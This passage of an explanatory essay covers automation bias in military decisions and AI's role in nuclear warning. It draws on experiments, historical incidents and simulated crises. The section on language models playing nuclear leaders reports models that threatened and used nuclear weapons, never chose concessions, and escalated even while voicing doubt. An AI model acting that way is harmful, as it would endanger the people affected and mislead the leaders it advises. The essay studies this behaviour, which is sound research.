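Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest military test of both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested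 or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct.

People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted their first answer about half the time. They may therefore have changed their answer in nearly half of those disagreements. They did so more often when the task was harder.

People with a little experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from an algorithm. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The pattern fits that explanation, but a changed answer is not always a mistake. Participants got only 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing,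 so many had good reason to take advice.

Officers might behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers, about 45 per cent of those invited, and may have differed from the public in more than their training.

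Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of a warning centre. Participants gave their own answer before receiving the machine's, whereas a warning officer usually starts from the alert. They also judged ten aircraft in a few minutes, while an officer may watch a system for years without seeing a real attack. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A very accurate warning system could therefore leave its operators badly prepared for its rare mistakes.

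Suppose an officer who trusts the computer confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and 95 per cent of false alarms. In peacetime, his confirmation raises the probability that an alarm is real only from 9.0 to 9.4 per cent. A president who thinks he is as independent as the officer in the earlier example will put it at 48 per cent.

People have caused deaths both by trusting automated systems and by disregarding them. In 2003, the Patriot air defence system's failures to identify aircraft correctly contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an organisation that followed the automated settings by default. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

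A 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children. It may be a more recent example of excessive trust, but its cause is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek report from November, cites American officials who blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped select targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

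### In charge with little to judge

A president who keeps the final decision may still depend entirely on machines for his information. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* imagines such a case, in which the whole chain from sensors to recommendation is automated. The system could narrow his judgement at several points. It might combine the sensor readings into a single figure, such as a 97 per cent chance of attack, which would hide the fact that two of the readings had passed through the same faulty computer. It might then leave out responses it ranked low. If the president asked why the figure was so high, the system's operators might be unable to explain, because nobody can trace how an advanced machine-learning system reaches a result through its millions of internal numbers.

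Automation can also remove the people who would have noticed something odd. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the Iran war, an American army corps used Maven to match the targeting performance of a unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That leaves far fewer people who might know that a building on the target list has become a school, or that a training exercise is under way.

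AI has probably not taken over nuclear warning to this extent. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that at the Pentagon its use in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Strategic Command relies on AI to interpret data. But presidents judge the likelihood of an attack partly from intelligence analysis, so AI could influence a launch decision without being connected to the warning sensors.

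In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul describe a workshop that simulated a crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted advice. They warn that such AI tools add their own biases to the ones people already have.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to let language models play national leaders to test what advice the models might give. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a tournament of 21 games, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and occasionally an accident replaced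 a model's choice with a more violent one.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from few games, and GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents only two games. In both, an accident turned an already extreme choice into all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

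*Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, by skyresearch, documents that several news outlets reported a figure of 95 per cent. This was the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, not the share in which they used nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, but the difference suggests that a model that seems cautious in tests without a deadline may not be cautious in a crisis.

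None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. An adviser like this could leave a president with only a list of attacks of different sizes, the kind of menu that worried Slovic and colleagues. The models also did not reliably hold back when they expressed doubt. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, but threatened a strategic strike on the same turn.

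Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. *AI Arms and Influence* cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

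Payne's results do not cover the stronger models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released. Some tendencies may persist, because he found strikingly similar behaviour in an earlier generation of models playing a simpler game. Changes in training may have removed others. A model advising the military would also have different instructions from one told to play a leader and win.

People already use such models to think about nuclear policy. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, used GPT-5.1 to simulate crises under different nuclear postures, running each scenario 100 times and varying the assumptions about alliances, leaders and forces. Repetition shows how much the model's answers vary but not whether they are right, because all 100 runs could reflect the same error about how governments behave.

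### The case for better analysis

Supporters of using AI to assist with warning and planning can point to evidence of poor human judgement. Most participants in The Nuclear Biscuit launched despite the uncertainty, many Americans in the Iran survey supported killing 100,000 civilians, and the crew of the *Vincennes* overruled a machine that was correct. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* warns about AI but accepts that it could resolve conflicting signals faster.

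Better analysis could also prevent false alarms from reaching anyone. If it cut the sensor's false alarms from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of the million peacetime periods, there would be 100 of them instead of 1,000. Half of all alarms would then be real, up from 9 per cent. A president would be right to take each alarm more seriously, but he would also be more likely to launch on the remaining false ones. If he had launched on 1 per cent of false alarms before and now launched on 10 per cent, the number of mistaken wars would be the same. Mistaken wars become less likely only if the share of false alarms he launches on rises by a smaller factor than the number of false alarms falls.

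Procedures could help with that. A warning officer could record his own assessment of the raw data before seeing the machine's, as participants did in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. A second system, with separate connections to the sensors, could look only for evidence that an alarm was false. It might have found the 1979 error in seconds. It would also mistake some real attacks for false alarms, and an enemy might learn to imitate the faults it looked for. A state would therefore need weapons that could survive an attack the system had missed.

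The claim that AI gives leaders more time to decide is stronger for nuclear warning than for most military uses. In the Iran war, American commanders used the hours Maven saved to strike more targets. A missile's flight time is fixed, so any minutes a computer saved could go to the president, but only if they were reserved for him under the procedure. Military planners could instead use them to offer him a launch option that had been too slow to carry out.
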